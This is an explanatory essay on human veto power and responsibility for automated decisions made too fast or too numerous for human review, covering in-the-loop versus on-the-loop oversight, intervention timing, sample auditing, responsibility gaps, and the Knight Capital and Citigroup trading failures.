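# Human veto and responsibility for automated decisions made at machine speed

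## Stopping a decision faster than human review

Machine-speed decisions are automated decisions made too fast, or in numbers too large, for a person to review each one before it takes effect. Share-trading programs, missile batteries, aircraft collision-avoidance equipment, self-driving cars, the software welfare agencies use to calculate debts, and AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) all make such decisions. A human veto is a person's power to block, stop or reverse them. Legislators often require that somebody hold this power. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. But the power is of little use to someone who learns of a fault too late, cannot see its cause or has no working control. These limits also affect responsibility, because it is hard to fairly blame a person for an outcome they had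 no real chance to prevent.

### Too fast, or too many

Some decisions take only milliseconds to seconds. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) reports a search of US share prices from 2006 to 2011 at millisecond resolution. It found crashes lasting less than 650 milliseconds and upward spikes lasting less than 950, both too short for a trader to react. Because nobody controls a financial market in real time, the study looks at how the choice of trading rules could offer protection. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compares such events across several years and still describes intervention as extremely difficult in high-speed trading.

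The number of decisions can also make human review impractical. A caseworker can check one benefit decision in a few minutes, but not ten thousand an hour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every step an AI agent takes as its chains of actions grow longer. It recommends human decisions at defined points, which developers and users choose based on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, with monitoring and batch review for the rest.

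When there are too many decisions to review, an organisation can hire more reviewers or assign the ones it has to the few decisions that matter most. Extra staff do not help when a decision is complete in half a second, before anyone could review it.

### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers say a human is "in the loop" when the system cannot act until a person has approved or contributed to the decision. A human is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person watches and may intervene.

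Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, restate the difference in terms of cause and effect. A person in the loop is constitutive, because the process yields no decision without their contribution. A person on the loop is corrective, because they stand outside a process that runs to its end by default but can prevent or change the result. They compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. In their example, from a well-known scale of automation, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, while at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and then proceeds. The scale treats this as one more step towards autonomy, but it reverses the effect of not responding. If the person is asleep, nothing happens at level 5, whereas the action goes ahead at level 6.

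If a person must approve every decision, the system can act no faster than that person can review, unless they stop exercising judgement. Someone who clicks "approve" all day without looking is in the loop by definition, but Baum and Laux do not count that person as an overseer. In their account, an overseer must be prepared for the task and in a position to monitor and intervene so as to reduce the risk substantially.

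One person can have several roles at once. In a car that asks the driver to confirm lane changes but chooses its own route, the driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for routing. The driver is neither for emergency braking, because the car brakes before anyone could correct it, but still has some control if they can adjust the braking thresholds beforehand.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would drop the loop image for most deployed decision systems. A robot's control circuit is a loop because sensor readings flow one way and instructions flow back, but a credit or triage decision has no such return path. Their main objection is that the phrase "human in the loop" is used to reassure people but leaves open what the person can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention has any effect. Baum and Laux keep the vocabulary but agree that the spatial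 metaphor hides more than it shows. Their causal test answers part of the objection by establishing what happens if the person does nothing, though it cannot establish whether the person is good at the job.

### Before, during, after and from outside

People can act on an automated decision at four points.

People can set limits before the system runs. A hard block is a limit that the operator cannot override, while a soft warning is an alert that the operator can dismiss to let the action proceed. Airbus airliners use hard blocks. In normal operation, the flight computer overrides any pilot command that would stall the aircraft (Elish, 2019, *Moral Crumple Zones*). Limits can also be set through permissions. An action envelope is the set of actions that an accountable person has authorised a system to take without asking, including the limits on those actions. For example, a shop might let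 an AI agent issue refunds up to a fixed sum. Advance limits work at any speed because people set them before the system runs, but they cover only what somebody foresaw. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes five criteria for deciding how much freedom to grant a system: the consequence of an action, whether it can be reversed, how urgent it is, how easily it can be verified, and how exposed it is to attackers.

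People can use a kill switch to halt a running system or withdraw its pending actions immediately. This helps only if the system has a safe state, a condition it can enter when stopped without causing further harm. A trading program can usually just stop placing orders, but an aircraft in flight cannot safely shut down. Less drastic interventions, unlike an emergency stop, leave the system able to resume. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of a self-parking car whose driver pauses it while a group of small children passes, or briefly takes the wheel to keep it off the ground around a tree. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly proposes that when a person holds one of a software agent's actions for review, only the steps that depend on that action's result should wait.

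After a decision is made, people can reverse it, or the person affected can appeal. However, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that some of an agent's actions may be impossible to reverse. Late review may also correct only the system's later behaviour. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who each reviewed at least five anonymous conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant that served 159 students. Over three months the tutors' feedback updated the model only once, and they remained unsure whether their interventions mattered. Slow review can still prevent harm if an organisation holds back a batch of decisions until someone has read them.

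Finally, someone outside the operation can step in: a supervisor, a regulator, a court, or another company whose services the system depends on. Baum and Laux recommend layers of oversight, in which some people watch individual decisions while others, elsewhere in the organisation, review patterns and legal compliance. Outsiders' judgement is less influenced by the habits of the people who work with the system every day, but outsiders usually act more slowly and know less. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what any overseer needs to act, including authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation, and an outside body may have ample authority but be unable to see what is happening.

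### The timing condition

The intervention window is the time between the first observable sign of a fault and the moment when the harm can no longer be prevented. A veto during operation works only if

time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < intervention window.

Suppose an operator needs 5 seconds to notice an alarm, 20 to understand it, 10 to decide and 5 to reach the control, for a total of 40 seconds. The operator can veto the decision if there is a minute to stop it, but not if there are only 30 seconds. Training and better displays might save the 10 seconds needed, but they could not cut the response time to the 650 milliseconds of a fast market crash.

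*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that these stages can overlap and that intervention need not wait for a full explanation. An automatic limit or a precautionary shutdown can respond to a warning signal before anyone understands the problem. In effect, people have decided in advance, and they accept some needless stops in return. A stop that comes after the first harmful actions may leave their consequences in place but still prevent further harmful actions. If a program keeps sending wrong orders, each new order has its own window for intervention.

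In 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) identified the need for a time criterion for operators' safety-related actions, including a test for when a plant must rely on automatic equipment instead. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, some reactors then required staff to switch the emergency cooling system between modes by hand after a loss of coolant, and the time required depended on the size of the break in the pipe. The time available to act can therefore vary with the fault, and the operator may not know how long it is.

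People who have enough time to intervene may still not understand what is happening. Elish recounts the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, which disconnected the autopilot and disabled the protection against stalling. One of the pilots then pulled the nose up and stalled the aircraft. The pilots needed to push the nose down, and for more than a minute they had plenty of height to do so. But the wing's angle to the airflow became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

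### Checking by sample

When there are too many decisions to review, organisations often check a sample, which can miss many errors. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions an hour and gets 0.1% of them wrong, or 10 an hour. Auditors who examine a random 1% see 100 decisions an hour, so they encounter their first error after 10 hours on average. By then the software has made about 100 errors.

The time it takes auditors to find the first error varies widely around the average. Each error has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that the first 100 are all missed is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. In roughly one case in twenty, the auditors will have found nothing after 30 hours and 300 errors.

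The figure of 100 does not depend on how fast the software runs or how often it errs. If a fault raised the error rate to 10%, the auditors would find their first error after about six minutes, but about 100 errors would still have occurred by then. Only a larger sample lowers the number. To find the first error after 10 instead of 100, the auditors would have to examine 10% of all decisions, or 1,000 an hour. At a minute each, that would take 17 people, compared with two for the 1% audit.

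These averages assume that auditors recognise every error they review, which human reviewers often fail to do. If they recognise half, the averages double to 20 hours and 200 errors. After one error is found, the others stay in force until somebody looks for them.

A second program could check every decision instead of a sample, but it may tend to miss the errors the first one makes. Ghanem writes the probability that an error escapes as the product of two average rates, the rate at which the builder makes errors and the rate at which the checker misses them, plus a covariance. The covariance is positive when the builder tends to err in the same cases that the checker tends to miss. Imagine a checker that misses 5% of errors planted by an independent party but 20% of those the software itself makes. In the example above, two errors an hour would slip through, rather than the one every two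 hours expected from the test with planted errors. Some measurements of pairs of models point in this direction, but Ghanem still treats as a hypothesis the broader claim that models with common origins fail together when they build, defend and test software. A human checker who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view also loses independence.

### Who answers for the outcome

When an automated system causes harm, different people or things can be responsible for it in different senses. If a city's billing software, after a faulty update, sends 5,000 residents false demands for money, the update caused the harm. The head of finance is answerable for it: she must explain what happened and why, even if she did nothing wrong. The city may be legally liable and have to repay the residents, and under strict liability a court needs no proof of fault. Whether anyone is to blame depends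 on what particular people intended, knew and could control. An organisation can settle answerability in advance, though not blame, by naming a decision owner, the identifiable person who has authority over a decision and must answer for it.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that some machines leave nobody to blame. On this view, a person is responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among suitable alternatives. An operator normally gains that control from the manufacturer's operating manual, which explains how the machine will behave. If the machine learns while in use, the manual can no longer reliably do this. Matthias imagines an office elevator that has adapted itself to the building's traffic and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. Nobody, including the manufacturer, could have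 predicted this. A responsibility gap arises when an automated system causes harm and no person fairly bears the blame. Having an expert verify every output would close the gap, but people often build such machines for settings where no expert is available. Expert verification is also impractical for machines that people build because experts are too slow.

The problem can arise without machines that learn. Matthias also describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio and loses it in a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nothing in this case learns, yet the technician is not to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, make the broader point that large bureaucracies produced gaps in blame long before learning machines, because so many people contribute to each outcome. They also describe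 gaps in other kinds of responsibility. Officials may be unable to explain a decision to the public, users may be unable to explain it to one another, and engineers may not see preventing harm as their duty. Their account fits machine-speed decisions better than one that rests on learning alone, because speed and volume can take control away from people even when their software is quite simple.

When responsibility for an automated system's failure is unclear, people sometimes blame an operator who had little control over it. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for such a person, who protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the impact. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, headlines blamed human error. Operators had made the accident worse by overriding an automatic safety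 system and shutting off pumps that should have kept running. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, and operators had to infer it from a tank that gave a misleading indication. Managers had also tolerated a troublesome pipe for weeks.

An accident does not always create a crumple zone, in which a human operator takes the blame for a system's failure. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame went to the software and its manufacturer. The technicians' only sign of a malfunction was patients' reports of pain, and the public heard of the accidents only after months of inquiry. Elish writes about public perceptions of fault, mainly in the United States, and does not address theories of legal liability.

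Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to establish what would justify holding someone responsible, and they set two necessary conditions. Being present is not enough, because a person who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on has no meaningful control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. An image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background failed this condition, even though its answers were right as long as the wolves stood in snow. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use can understand what it can do and also understands that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects.

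The same person must have both kinds of understanding. If programmers know a weapon's limits but think only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition. However, tracing can include earlier choices. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of the earlier choice to drink, and a pilot who failed to check the cockpit systems before a flight may be responsible for a collision that was unavoidable by the time the danger became apparent. For machine-speed decisions, this places control with whoever set the limits or approved the launch, even if nobody could have acted in the final second.

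Meeting the two conditions does not make a system good, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can meet both. The conditions also do not specify whose reasons count. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) observes that control in automated driving may be spread over government, regulators, manufacturers and the driver. For organisations where one role has the responsibility and another has the controls, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends moving the responsibility to the role that already has the controls.

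## Knight Capital's runaway trading system, 2012

For about 45 minutes on the morning of August 1, 2012, a faulty order router at the American brokerage Knight Capital made share trades that nobody had requested. The firm, which then accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million. The main account of the failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US share-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

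### How one server went wrong

The router, called SMARS, split a customer's order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. In July 2012 Knight was adding code to SMARS so that customers could take part in the Retail Liquidity Program, which the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) planned to open on August 1.

Knight meant the new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight marked orders for the new program by reusing a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. This was safe only if Power Peg was gone from every server that might read the flag.

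Power Peg also no longer stopped when an order was filled. When Knight still used it, a counter added up the shares traded for each parent order and ended the child orders once the parent was full. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. If the router was filling a customer's order for 1,000 shares by buying 100 at a time, it would now keep buying after the tenth purchase instead of stopping.

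From July 27, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. No written procedure required a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission. On August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's systems recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but that information never reached the router.

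### The damage, by the second

While processing 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 per order. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

| | Total | Average per second over 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trades | 4 million | about 1,500 |
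| Shares traded | 397 million | about 147,000 |
| Unwanted positions, bought and sold | $6.65 billion | about $2.5 million |
| Loss | $460 million | about $170,000 |

The trading behind these averages was uneven. The Daily Beast's *How Wall Street Computers Almost Killed Knight Trading* reports that NYSE volume was six times its usual level at 9:58 a.m. and back to normal 17 minutes later. The loss per second is the most artificial of the figures, because Knight did not lose the money at a steady rate and lost some of it after the router had stopped. INSEAD Knowledge's *Knight Capital Group* recounts that Knight, in its hurry to get rid of the shares, sold some of them cheaply.

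Most of the trades could not be reversed. The NYSE cancelled trades in only six stocks, according to IEEE Spectrum's *“Technology Issue” Roils Stock Market*. Other investors were left with prices that Knight's orders had helped to create, which were worse for some and better for others than they would otherwise have been. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during those 45 minutes. Wagner (2012) reported in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* that shares in Wizzard Software rose above $14, after closing at $3.50 the night before.

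### Why the people who saw it did not stop it

The first sign came at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began sending automatic emails as the router processed orders for pre-market trading. The emails named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". By the opening at 9:30, the system had sent 97 of them to a group of staff. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to find the fault. The intervention window was generous under the timing condition, since staff had 89 minutes to compare eight servers before the runaway trading began, but they did not use that time because nobody detected the problem.

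Once the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in the 33 Account, an internal account that held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where this one came from. Their main tool for watching risk, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had gone through. It displayed no limits, so users had to remember the limit for each account. It raised no alarms, and in heavy trading it fell behind and showed wrong figures.

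The 33 Account had a limit of $2 million. At the average rate, the unwanted positions would have exceeded it in less than a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to the router, so exceeding it had no effect on outgoing orders.

Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced reported in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* that some Knight employees and NYSE officials sent alarmed messages to Knight's managers within minutes of the opening. Exchange officials telephoned Knight at about 9:35, according to a press report reposted on Slashdot and based on unnamed sources. Knight's traders and their supervisors struggled to find the problem, and the exchange had to call several times before it decided to shut the firm off. If Knight's positions grew at a steady rate, it had built up about a ninth of them by the first call. The SEC wrote only that Knight stopped sending the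 orders, so it is unclear whether the firm or the exchange ended the episode.

Silver-Greenberg and colleagues noted that a trading firm can usually hit a kill switch when a program runs out of control. It is doubtful that Knight had a usable one, and American rules did not explicitly require it, unlike the European rules discussed in Citigroup's case. Even with a switch, Knight would have needed to decide who should press it and when. It had no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident, including on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

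Knight also had a reason to stay connected because it was a market maker, a firm that offers to buy and sell shares throughout the day so that others can trade. Market makers are expected to stay in the market, and Cendrowski (2012) pointed out in *Why Knight won't be the only one* that this makes switching off harder for them than for other fast traders. An employee who disconnected over a false alarm would have had to answer for the lost business, with no written rule to justify the decision, so people understandably kept looking for the cause instead.

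### A repair that spread the fault

Knight relied mainly on its technology team, who tried to find and fix the problem while the router kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly.

The new code was sound, and the trouble came from its absence on one machine. Suspecting the new code was still reasonable, because undoing a change often helps when software fails on the day of the change. But orders carrying the flag kept arriving, and with the new code gone, the flag started Power Peg on the other seven servers as well.

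The SEC did not estimate how much of the loss followed from this step. The team intervened while they could still prevent further orders, but before they understood the fault. If they had halted the router first, they could have tried different repairs, and a wrong one would have delayed them only a little. With a written rule to stop first and investigate afterwards, they would not have had to argue for a halt at 9:40 in the morning. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance of this kind.

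### What Rule 15c3-5 required

Knight already had a legal duty to limit this sort of damage automatically. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. One of the rule's targets was "naked" access, in which a broker lets customers send orders to an exchange in the broker's name with little or no checking. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) cites an estimate that such orders made up 38% of daily US share trading. It also describes an afternoon in September 2008 when one firm's erroneous orders drove Google's share price down by as much as 93%.

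Under the rule, a broker must have automatic controls that check orders before they reach the market. They must be reasonably designed to block any order that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also catch orders that look wrong in price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. The broker may buy the software from an outside supplier, but it cannot leave the checks to its customers. Only the broker may adjust the controls, which it can do during trading, so customers cannot override the limits. Some firms objected that the checks would slow orders down and reduce trading. The SEC agreed that this was likely but decided that the protection justified it.

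Several of Knight's systems checked orders before they reached the SMARS router, but the controls on the router's output were much weaker. Knight did limit order prices to within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but the limit did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, and the 212 orders were of that kind. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Such a check could have caught the fault very early, because it would only have had to detect that far more orders were going out than had come in, without identifying the cause.

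Knight also lacked a firm-wide capital limit that could block orders. If it had set one at $100 million and linked it to the router, the orders would have stopped after about 40 seconds at the average rate, well before the exchange's first call. One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed a set limit on profit and loss.

### What the chief executive signed

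The rule also requires the broker to review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive to certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. Several firms objected when the SEC proposed this. Some wanted a chief risk officer, a chief compliance officer or an outside firm to sign instead. One argued that a chief executive is unlikely to be a specialist in risk management or computerised controls and would have to hire a consultant.

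The SEC replied that it had expected this. It estimated that the annual review and its paperwork would take an average broker 45 hours, including five hours of the chief executive's time. Specialists would do most of the work, and the chief executive would review it and sign. The SEC wanted the most senior person in the firm to have this responsibility, partly so that business and compliance staff would talk to each other.

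In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that the firm had "processes" in place to comply with the rule. He did not certify that the controls complied, and the SEC treated this omission as a violation in itself, since a firm can have processes for meeting a standard and still fall short of it. The SEC accepted that the wording was a drafting error, that the chief executive had not noticed it, and that he believed he was certifying compliance. Before signing, he had received a report with sub-certifications from eight senior employees. The report contained a similar error, and all eight also believed that Knight complied.

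Correct wording would not have changed what happened on August 1. The chief executive believed the correct statement, so he would presumably have signed it even though it was false.

The reviews behind the nine signatures were weak. In Knight's first assessment of its controls, in 2011, staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order. Later reviews left the same gaps, and staff disagreed about whether some of the written procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to note that they existed.

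The written description of the controls was also incomplete, and the chief executive knew when he signed the certification that revisions were pending. The description omitted, among other things, a market-making desk that had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 by mistakenly continuing to use test data after a weekend exercise. Knight fixed that system and added a line to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. It added the desk to the description in July 2012, four months after the certification and weeks before the router failed.

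A signature identifies who owns a decision and gives that person a reason to ask questions before signing, but it cannot supply knowledge that nobody in the firm has. The Power Peg defect was nearly seven years old in March 2012, and Knight had never run the test that could have revealed it. Eight sub-certifications are not eight separate checks if the people signing them rely on the same inventory, because they will all miss whatever it leaves out. Knight's chief executive had agreed to answer for the controls but was not in a position to know their weak points, so he did not meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition.

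When the SEC (2013) announced the settlement, Daniel Hawke, who led its market abuse unit, said that brokers must take each component of their systems and "ask themselves what would happen if the component malfunctions". A chief executive who is not a programmer can still use the five hours to ask that question and insist that somebody test the answer. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes periodic tests of the controls as the basis for the annual certification. For a router, such a test might mean sending it simulated orders beyond its limit and checking that it stops.

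A certificate signed in March could not cover software that Knight installed in July, but a careful reviewer could still have found in March that the firm had no procedure for checking installations. The certification requirement is also hard to judge from Knight alone, because a firm that finds and repairs a fault before its chief executive signs does not end up in an enforcement case.

### Who answered for it

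The October 2013 settlement was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, accepted a censure and agreed to hire an independent consultant to examine its software development and controls, recommend changes, and then certify that the controls were reasonably designed. Unlike the chief executive's certificate, the consultant's came with a full outside examination and a follow-up review.

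The penalty equalled less than 3% of the trading loss. According to Wagner, Knight took a further charge of $143 million for damage to its brand and competitive position. It also needed about $400 million from new investors to survive. In July 2013 its parent company merged with another trading firm, GETCO, so the brokerage already had a new owner when the SEC imposed the penalty.

The SEC's order was against the brokerage alone and penalised no individual. The SEC referred to the chief executive, the eight senior employees and the technician only by role. FINRA and the exchanges can also discipline people, so individuals may have been penalised elsewhere. The technician who missed the eighth server would have been an obvious moral crumple zone, but the SEC focused on the lack of a second check and on the firm's other controls.

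The SEC also found that Knight had broken the rules "willfully", although it accepted that the error in the certificate was unintentional. In US securities law, "willfully" means only that the person with the duty knows what they are doing, even if they don't know they are breaking a rule. The SEC held the company responsible even for the certificate violation, although only the chief executive or an equivalent officer can sign that document.

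The duties that Knight breached still apply. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) sets out its staff's reading of the rule but is not binding. FINRA later began requiring people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms to register with it, which identifies the individuals doing work that the chief executive's certificate covers only indirectly.

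In June 2026 the SEC proposed a small amendment to Rule 15c3-5 as a side effect of a plan to repeal the trade-through rule, which is meant to stop trades at prices worse than those displayed elsewhere. Brokers that route orders for an exchange to comply with the trade-through rule are exempt from most of Rule 15c3-5. Under the SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), that exemption would survive only for options. The automatic limits, the annual review and the chief executive's certificate would not change. The proposal was still pending in October 2026, when *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported that the changes could come in early 2027.

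## Citigroup's mistaken share sale, 2022

On the morning of May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order to sell $444 billion. The firm's systems stopped most of the order but sold $1.4 billion of shares in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled it. Several European share indexes dropped sharply for a few minutes, and the firm lost $48 million. Unlike Knight, whose router had no working limit on what it sent out, Citigroup had hard blocks, soft warnings and two teams watching trades in real time.

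Two British regulators investigated the sale. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises their financial soundness. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) give nearly identical accounts of the morning.

### From $58 million to $444 billion

A client had asked to sell futures on a world share index, and the trader wanted to offset part of the resulting risk by selling European shares. A spreadsheet tool that could have worked out the list of shares was unavailable, so the trader typed the order into the order-entry system, which accepted an order's size in either dollars or index units. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. At roughly $7,700 a unit, this created sell orders in 349 shares, worth $444 billion in all.

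The trader then checked one figure on the screen, which should have shown the basket's total value. The software calculated this figure by multiplying the number of units by the previous day's closing price. The data feed for that price was down, so the software used −1 instead and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

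At 8:56 a.m. a window opened listing 711 warnings, with 18 lines visible at a time. To read them all, the trader would have had to scroll through 40 screenfuls. The window offered two choices, "Cancel all" and "Override soft warnings", and the trader chose the second without scrolling. A final window showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

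The timeline below also draws on a disciplinary decision by the Finnish stock exchange, published in Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*. All times are London time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:48 a.m. | The desk that monitors the firm's own trades hands over to another desk because of staff leave |
| 8:54 | The trader enters 58 million in the wrong box |
| 8:56 | The trader overrides the soft warnings and confirms the order |
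| 8:56:40 | An algorithm starts selling, and 284 alerts about large orders appear within six seconds |
| By about 9:02 | An index of European shares outside Britain is just over 4% below its previous close |
| 9:07 | The trader sees an unexpected position on a risk screen |
| 9:10:30 | The trader cancels the order after several attempts |
| 9:31 | A risk-control team emails the covering desk about the alerts and gets no reply |
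| 10:09 | Nasdaq learns the cause, having contacted Citigroup itself |
| 1:08 p.m. | Citigroup applies to have trades cancelled |
| About 1:30 | The risk-control team follows up its email |

### What the hard blocks caught

Two hard blocks in the order-entry system applied that morning. One stopped any single-stock order worth more than $2 billion, and the other stopped any order for more than 200 million shares. Both checked each of the 349 orders separately, so the value limit would not have stopped a basket of 349 orders worth $1.9 billion each, or $663 billion in total.

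| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the algorithmic trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The first two stops account for the $255 billion that never reached the algorithm. The seven refusals at the second stage resulted from missing data and markets closed for the holiday, not from size. $189 billion minus $163 billion is $26 billion, slightly more than the $24.6 billion in the FCA's table. The $1.4 billion difference equals the amount sold, so the FCA may already have deducted the sales.

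The regulators also give different counts of the hard blocks, and neither explains the difference. The FCA counts 58 orders stopped at order entry, while the PRA counts 65 hard-block alerts among the 711. Seven orders may have triggered two alerts each by exceeding both the value limit and the share limit. The algorithmic system also refused seven orders, but they are a less likely explanation because they had already passed the order-entry window, where the PRA places all 65 alerts.

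Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on the total value of a basket, introduced in May 2013 and set at $4 billion in 2022. Citigroup had not added it to the European version of the same software, and neither regulator gives a reason. A second hard block, which could also have stopped every order, prevented the London desk from sending an order directly to an exchange if it exceeded 95% of a share's average daily trading volume. This block did not cover orders sent through the algorithm.

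Citigroup installed both missing blocks in London on May 13, eleven days after the incident, and cut the limit for a single share from $2 billion to $250 million. The basket limit was again $4 billion. It would block a repeat of the $444 billion order but allow a basket almost 70 times as large as the trader had intended, and larger than the $1.4 billion the firm sold on the morning of the incident.

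Once trading began, the algorithm's slow pace limited the damage. It was designed to spread an order over the day in line with usual trading volume, so it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion when the trader cancelled the order. An algorithm designed to sell quickly could have sold much more in the same 14 minutes.

### Why the soft warnings did not work

The order-entry system had a soft limit of $100 million on the total value of a basket, and the order was more than 4,000 times that amount. But the warning was at the bottom of the 711 lines, and because of the missing price data it contained no figure, only a note that the total could not be found.

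Traders were also used to dismissing this window. After a smaller mishap on the same desk in November 2020, a trader said it appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Citigroup's internal auditors had reported in August 2020 that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides were appropriate. An override therefore took a trader one click, while "Cancel all" meant starting the order again.

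Both regulators criticised the window's design because traders could dismiss all the warnings without scrolling. But the final confirmation was short and displayed the $196 billion total, and it did not stop the order either. A soft warning leaves the decision with the person who has just made the mistake, and that person may be confident that the order is right. This trader had just seen the expected number on the screen. A hard block works however confident the trader is, if someone has set it at a sensible level.

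### Two monitoring teams and a chance discovery

The desk that normally monitored Citigroup's own algorithmic trades was short of staff, with one post vacant for a year. The desk covering for it on May 2 usually watched clients' orders. Its screen displayed 284 alerts, each for an order above $25 million, and staff could have seen from them that all the orders came from one trader. But clients were asking why the market was falling, so the staff telephoned other trading desks and read news services to find out. They did not learn that Citigroup was responsible until a senior manager told them, after the trader had cancelled the orders.

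A separate risk-control team was meant to provide an independent check. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders.

The trader found the error by chance at 9:07, after opening a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The screen showed an $800 million position that would gain from falling prices, growing quickly and concentrated in Europe. It should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain from rising prices.

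Detecting the error took more than ten minutes, although the first alerts appeared within seconds. Understanding it, deciding what to do and acting took another three and a half minutes. At the average rate, each minute of delay added about $100 million in sales. The PRA concluded that if staff had passed on the alerts, the trader could have cancelled the sale immediately.

### Who can stop the trading

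The firm has the broadest power to stop its own orders. Article 12 of RTS 6, the EU's technical rules for firms that use algorithmic trading, requires a firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. This must cover orders from individual traders, desks and clients, and the firm must be able to tell which algorithm and which person or desk is responsible for each order. Staff can then cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest of the business running. Compliance staff must have either direct access to the kill functionality or constant contact with somebody who does.

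Britain kept this duty after leaving the EU, and the FCA did not find that Citigroup had breached it. The trader still needed several attempts, despite knowing exactly what to cancel.

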